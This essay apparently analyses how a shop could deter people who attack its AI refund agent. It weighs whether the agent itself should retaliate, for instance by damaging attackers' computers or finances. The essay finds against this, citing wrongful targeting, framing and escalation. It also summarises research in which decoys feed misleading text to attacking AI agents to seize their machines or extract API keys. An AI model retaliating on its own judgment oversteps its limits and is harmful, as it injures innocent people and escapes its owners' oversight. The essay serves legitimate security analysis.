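A workable rule could let testers register under their real names and fail as often as they like. They would have to report any success promptly, take no real money and leave other customers' data alone. The law would punish testers who misused a success. Suppose a weakness is worth $10,000 to an attacker and the shop pays a $2,000 bounty for it. If the shop catches half of those who misuse such a weakness, reporting it pays better on average when the penalty exceeds $16,000. Registration makes that catch rate more realistic, since the shop knows whom to pursue and can compare later attacks with the logs of each tester's attempts.

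A free practice copy of the agent, with play money, would be riskier without registration, because attackers could find a weakness in it and then exploit that weakness in the real shop.

Some well-meaning testers are students or hobbyists who won't register. The rule could protect them too if they report a success before anyone catches them, but a tester who has only failed has nothing to report. A court could therefore require evidence of a plan to profit or do harm, such as a false claim for real money, rather than treat many failed attempts as proof of guilt.

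## Would an agent willing to retaliate do better?

Courts are slow and can't reach every attacker, so a designer might consider letting the agent punish attackers itself. A banned attacker loses at most the value of their access, or the price of a new account if that is lower. They can lose far more if the agent damages their computer, savings or reputation. This damage can also hurt attackers who don't value access, such as someone who hides instructions in a product review and never opens an account with the shop.

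### The case for hitting back

In *Beyond Denial*, a Stimson Center report, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) argue that defence and quick recovery do little to deter computer attacks. Hackers may lose an exploit when an attack fails, but this hardly makes their next attempt more difficult, and they may have learned something about the defences. Siebens and Pytlak conclude that attackers will be deterred only if they expect consequences that outweigh their gains.

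Siebens and Pytlak cite the volume of attacks as evidence that defence isn't deterring anyone. Microsoft reportedly blocks 600 million a day. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many there would be if defences were worse. Punishment has an unimpressive record too. Siebens and Pytlak say that the United States has sanctioned hundreds of people and organisations over computer attacks since 2015, and that countries publicly blamed for attacks don't appear to have cut back much. They think governments have punished too inconsistently for the threat to work, which is plausible but hard to test.

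Defenders of denial reply that punishment suits nuclear weapons better than computer attacks. *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace* (Lonergan, 2021) takes this position, but the denial it proposes relies mainly on operations against attackers' own capabilities, so neither side of the debate considers blocking alone enough. An agent that broke into an attacker's computer to disable their tools would be retaliating in the sense used here, even if its owner called this denial.

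Both sides mainly address what governments should do. Siebens and Pytlak say private companies should not be encouraged to penalise foreign attackers without government approval. Their argument therefore supports prosecutions and sanctions more than retaliation by a shop's agent.

An agent may still be able to threaten retaliation more credibly than a government can. An article from NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, argues that threats to retaliate by computer are not credible enough to deter attacks below the level of armed conflict. Once an attack has failed, retaliating has a downside for the target and undoes nothing, so an attacker may doubt that it will happen. A designer could remove some of this doubt by programming the agent to retaliate every time and publishing the program. Using a mathematical model of deterrence, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita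 and Wolitzky (2020) found in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that defenders do better if they can commit to a retaliation policy in advance.

### How large the penalty would have to be

In the example of the $10,000 prize and a one in a thousand chance of success, each attempt is worth $10 to the attacker on average. If attempts are free, retaliation must therefore cost the attacker an average of about $10 per failure to deter further attempts. The table compares the penalty this requires with the effect of a ban the attacker can never get around.

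| Share of failures traced to the attacker | Penalty needed to deter | Chance that a permanent ban stops the attacker before they succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $20 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | About $1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About $100,000 | 9% |

When the shop can trace half of all failures, retaliation adds little, since losing a $20 deposit or subscription would be enough to deter attackers. The case for retaliation is strongest when the shop can trace only one failure in 100. A permanent ban would then stop most attackers before they succeed, but it might not deter them from trying. The remaining 9% chance of the prize is worth about $900, so someone with nothing else to lose would still try. A $1,000 penalty would deter that person.

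If the shop traces only one failure in 10,000, the ban fails and retaliation needs a penalty that few attackers could pay. For retaliation to deter an attacker with only $5,000 to lose, the shop has to trace at least one failure in 500. An agent may also be unable to reach what the attacker owns. An attacker can run a script from a server rented for a few cents an hour and keep nothing valuable on it, so destroying the server would hurt them about as much as closing a disposable account.

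Exclusion and retaliation both require the shop to link an attempt to whoever made it, but retaliation also requires finding the attacker or their property. If the shop could link attempts to attackers more reliably, both would work better, but bans and deposits would often be enough. They wouldn't be enough against an identifiable attacker who doesn't want access, such as a known competitor, but the shop could sue that competitor, which is safer than attacking it.

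### Hitting the wrong person

Baliga and colleagues separate three mistakes a defender can make: missing an attack, blaming the wrong attacker, and seeing an attack where there was none. Governments have made all three. In 1998, the US Defense Department found intruders in military networks and traced them to Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, where the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before learning that the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

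Blaming the wrong person harms someone innocent and weakens the threat, because the real attacker escapes. Suppose the shop traces one failed attempt in 100 but blames the wrong person in a tenth of those cases. The penalty then has to rise from about $1,000 to about $1,100 to deter attackers equally well. For every thousand failed attempts, the agent would retaliate ten times and hit an innocent person once.

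False alarms are worse in one respect, because they continue when there are no attacks. Suppose the agent mistakes one honest request in 10,000 for an attack and retaliates. At a shop with 100,000 honest requests a month, it would do about $1,000 of damage to each of ten innocent people every month. If the threat deterred every attacker, the agent would retaliate only against innocent people.

Mistakes also change how other attackers behave. In Baliga and colleagues' model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that attacker more and everyone else less. The others then have less to fear and attack more often. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China first, "this gives North Korea and Iran impunity". Likewise, a refund agent that blamed its most troublesome customers for every odd request would make it safer for other customers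 to cheat.

Better information can weaken deterrence in the model. This can happen if the defender detects more attacks but can't tell who made them. It can also happen if the defender seeks too much certainty, since it may then stop acting on evidence it would once have considered good enough. Baliga and colleagues recommend retaliating more after some kinds of attack, but possibly less when it is especially unclear who was responsible. An agent that followed this advice would seldom retaliate against accounts with no history, which many probing attackers use.

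### Retaliation on someone else's behalf

A third party can deliberately cause mistaken retaliation. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses to cast suspicion on North Korea. When Baliga and colleagues added this tactic to their model, the best attackers to imitate were the more aggressive ones and those whose attacks were easiest to detect and attribute. In a shop, the person imitated might be a customer with a long record of baseless claims under their own name.

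Framing somebody is cheap, because a $5 account in their name and a few failed attacks could be enough to trigger $1,000 of damage. Framing is easier at shops that are worse at tracing attackers, and it also does more harm there because those shops need larger penalties to deter attacks.

An attacker who can steer the agent into harming a chosen victim doesn't need to frame anyone, and that ability makes a successful manipulation worth more. The break-even cost for the $50 refund was 10 cents a request. At the same success rate, it rises to $10 if a rival of the victim would pay $5,000 for the damage. The ability to retaliate, which was meant to discourage attacks, would then make the agent a more attractive target.

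### Escalation between agents

A shop's agent will increasingly deal with other companies' agents, and some of these may retaliate too. Suppose a purchasing agent resends a request a hundred times because of a network fault. The shop's agent mistakes this for probing and retaliates, doing $10 of damage. If each side then answers with 10% more damage than it suffered, the damage per round passes $1,000 within 50 rounds, which two programs could complete in under a minute. If each answers with 10% less, the damage shrinks toward zero and totals about $100.

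A designer could therefore try to make every response milder than the attack that caused it. But the two sides may disagree about how much harm was done. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri warn in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, that a victim may intend a proportionate response that the original attacker sees as excessive. The rules for fair responses are less settled for computer attacks than for conventional war. Requiring a person to approve each act of retaliation would prevent a fast escalation, but at the volumes a shop deals with, people might approve most requests without looking closely.

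### Retaliation in wargames

Harding and colleagues ran three wargames in which experts played senior US officials responding to a deadly computer attack. In the first, a blackout killed a few people, and one security firm blamed the Russian government while another blamed activists. Some players were ready to act against Russia anyway, but others wanted to wait for proof. One complained of being "not sure who to impose costs against". In the second, a poisoned water supply in Chicago killed people, and intelligence agencies suspected China without being sure. Uncertainty slowed the players' response in both games. In the third, a dam breach killed thousands, the agencies confidently blamed Iran, and players immediately called for military strikes.

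The games suggest that people hesitate when they don't know whom to punish. The death toll and the strength of the suspected country changed too, so the games can't show how much of the difference came from that uncertainty. Players also agreed that retaliating only with cyberattacks was unlikely to deter further attacks. An automated agent would hesitate only when its designer had programmed it to. Its lack of hesitation could make its threats more credible, but could also remove the delay in which a person might discover that the evidence was wrong.

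The most encouraging result for supporters of punishment comes from Tantalus, a game described in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026). Normally nobody can observe successful deterrence, because a deterred attack looks the same as one that nobody planned. In Tantalus, players choose an action, then receive any threats from their opponents, and can change their minds before the action takes effect. The researchers can therefore count the attacks that players planned and then abandoned.

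Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were as likely to stop a planned computer attack as a conventional one. But players made threats far less often when they expected a computer attack, apparently because they thought the attack was inevitable. Threats to retaliate with a computer attack were less effective than nuclear threats.

This is good evidence against the view that computer attackers ignore threats, but it is less informative about a refund agent. The players represented countries in a crisis, with a handful of opponents and a lot to lose. A customer with a disposable account is one of thousands and can more easily ignore a threat of punishment. An attacker who has failed 500 times without penalty has also seen that the threat is empty.

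### Defences that strike back at AI attackers

Researchers have built systems that retaliate against an AI agent while it attacks a computer. The defender doesn't need to know who the attacker is, because these systems work through the attacking agent's own connection. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tested one called Mantis in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, which sets up decoy services next to the real ones. When an attacking agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis returns misleading text that either keeps the agent busy indefinitely or leads it to give the defender control of the attacker's machine.

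Mantis took over the attacker's machine in eight to ten out of ten runs of each main test. Attackers reached the real target at most once in ten runs, whereas without Mantis most succeeded nine or ten times. The researchers deliberately chose very easy targets, which gave attackers less time to fall for a decoy. Mantis waits until someone breaks into a decoy before it strikes back, which reduces false alarms because few honest visitors would break into one. But the attackers ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), reports a 90% success rate for another 2024 system that disrupts attacking agents.

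Newer attackers are harder to retaliate against. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested a system that tries to get the attacking agent to hand over its API key. They ran eight publicly available attack programs with two models each, three times per combination. The system obtained a key in nine of 48 runs (18.8%). Attackers reached the real target in 79.2% of runs, compared with 95.8% with no defence.

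All nine keys came from attackers running on DeepSeek models. The system never got one in 18 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5, which often recognised the trick and refused. Those attackers reached the real target in 16 of the 18 runs, compared with 17 when nothing was defending it. One program running on DeepSeek models also kept its key, because its tools ran in an isolated environment without access to it. The exact rates are uncertain, with three runs per combination, but retaliation worked best against weaker models and careless set-ups and missed the attackers a defender should worry about most.

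In the $10,000 example, a system that could successfully retaliate after 18.8% of failed attempts would need a penalty of only about $53 to deter the attacker. No penalty is large enough to deter a well-protected attacker if the retaliation never succeeds. A captured key may also be stolen, as the keys in Microsoft's lawsuit allegedly were, so running up charges on it could punish a victim. The defender could instead report the key to the AI company, which could cancel it. This would cut off the attacker without damaging anything and protect the key's owner.

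Defenders can also study an attacking agent without harming anyone. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that reveal which AI model is behind an attack. The decoys identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and how the agents wrote still revealed their model when they had been told to lie about it. The defender learns which model is attacking, but not who is using it. That could still help if the company that runs the model can search its records for the attack and close the account, but nobody can do that for a model the attacker has downloaded. The paper sets aside methods that break into the attacker's machine as not generally applicable, because they can count as hacking back.

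None of these experiments measures deterrence, because the researchers told each agent to attack and no human attacker had the chance to decide against it. The closest result comes from work mentioned in Pasquini and Reworr's paper, in which attacking agents skip computers they suspect are decoys. If real attackers did the same, an owner might keep some of them away by making a real server look like a trap. But attackers who can recognise traps can also avoid them and concentrate on the real target. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that advanced agents learn to get past fixed decoys. The system it describes keeps adding new decoys as the agent explores, and it doesn't strike back.

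### Who may hit back

US law has long barred private companies from hacking their attackers, but on 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that relaxes this ban for a few of them. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains that the memorandum directs the government to authorise vetted companies to spy on and disrupt suspected foreign criminal hacking groups under federal oversight. According to Stanciuc's *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (2026), the programme excludes hackers who work for a foreign state from its targets.

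The memorandum covers selected companies acting under government supervision against foreign groups, so it does not permit a shop to retaliate against a customer who keeps asking for a refund. Even so, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports that it prompted warnings about escalation and about blaming the wrong party. An automated agent acting on a few lines of text would have less evidence and less supervision than those companies.

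### Probing and extortion

An agent can also discourage attackers without punishing them by making sure that they gain nothing. This works better against extortion than against probing. Suppose a customer threatens to post a thousand false reviews unless the agent pays $10,000. If the customer is certain that the agent never gives in to threats, they have nothing to gain from making the threat or spending time carrying it out.

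A shop's rule against undeserved refunds doesn't work the same way. A customer who rewords a refund request a thousand times already knows that the shop doesn't mean to pay, but is betting that the agent will fail to follow the rule at least once. Announcing the rule more firmly doesn't make that failure less likely.

A threatener who doubts that the agent always refuses can probe it by making a threat and seeing whether it gives in. If the threatener carries out every threat, at a cost of $5 each, and has the same prize and odds in mind as the earlier attacker who paid $5 a try, they would quit after about 300 refusals. By then the shop would have suffered about 300 rounds of false reviews. A threatener who only bluffs spends nothing, so they never have to quit.

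A failed probe leaves the shop with little more than the effort of answering it, while a failed threat may end in real harm to the target. Tobias Baumann, a researcher on the risks of conflict between AI systems, proposed "surrogate goals" in 2018 to limit that harm. The designer gives an agent an additional goal that matters to nobody, hoping that threateners will threaten that goal instead of something valuable. If a threat is then carried out, little is lost. But the agent has to respond to these threats as it would have responded to serious ones, or threateners will go back to the serious ones. It therefore gives in as often as before, so surrogate goals do nothing to discourage probing.

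An agent disposed to punish might discourage both threats and probes, since either would bring retaliation. It would also make some conflicts worse. Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is about how capable AI systems could end up in destructive conflicts, for example because they are uncertain about each other or can't make credible commitments. An agent that always punishes has made a commitment, but this doesn't help if the other side doesn't know about it, doesn't believe it, or has made an equally firm commitment of its own. In the last case, both sides carry out their threats and end up worse off.

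The designer may also find it hard to limit retaliation to the intended cases. A person who retaliates unwisely usually does so once and can learn from it, but a company may run the same agent in thousands of conversations at once. An attacker who found a reliable way to provoke the agent could do so in all of them before anyone noticed.
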